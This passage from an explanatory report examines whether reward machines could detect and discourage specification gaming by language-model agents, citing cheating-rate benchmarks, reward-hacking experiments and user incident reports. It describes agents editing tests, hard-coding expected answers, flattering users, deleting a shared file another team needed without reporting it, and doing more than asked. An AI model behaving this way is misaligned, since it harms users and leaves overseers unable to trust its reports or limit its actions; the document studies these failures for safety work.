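None of these studies tested reward machines. The capture-the-flag specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, while the table for the coffee machine has six rows and shows directly what happens after each event. The participants had no software to help them, and the studies did not compare formulas with alternatives such as a page of reward code, which people might read even less accurately. The results are good evidence against relying on a person to approve a formula by reading it, but much weaker evidence against reward machines that a designer can run and test.

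### Cheating by language-model agents

Specification gaming is now a practical problem with agents built on language models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test:

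| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to examine.

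How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, so catching one agent does not necessarily deter the others.

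A reward machine could discourage such behaviour in training only if a program could detect the relevant events. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A suitable vocabulary for this task is easy to imagine: "deleted the file", "owner released the file" and "filed a report". The machine could give its reward only if these happened in the right order. Other kinds of cheating are less convenient:

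| Behaviour | Possible proposition | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | test file changed | keeping the detector out of the agent's reach |
| Deleting a file that others need | file deleted before its owner released it | knowing who owns and uses each file |
| Writing code that only returns the expected test answers | none that a simple program can detect reliably | judging what the code is for |
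| Telling users what they want to hear | none | judging whether the answer is sincere |

For the third kind, Gabor and colleagues found that a language model was highly effective at judging clear cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. Such a judge could supply the proposition "answers hard-coded", but it would be a learned detector, with the risks of one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to label cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases.

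*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can detect with certainty, without a judge, when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable vocabulary for the planted loopholes, but an agent trained to avoid them may still find others.

Specification gaming may also happen when nobody is computing a reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes learning to exploit a reward during training from exploiting a badly worded task after training, and tests the second in eight settings, three of them coding. A reward machine can influence that behaviour only through earlier training, although its automaton could still serve as a monitor or filter during use.

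User complaints suggest that a minority of AI failures involve detectable events. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an online collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories. The reports are unverified, and people probably post about some problems more than others. The categories most likely to leave a clear event in a log are destructive actions, unauthorised access or communication, misuse of credentials, and test tampering. Together they account for at most 28% of the incidents, and test tampering alone accounts for 1.2%.

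The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user asked. A reward machine could include the proposition "changed something outside the task", but only if the user had said beforehand what the task included.
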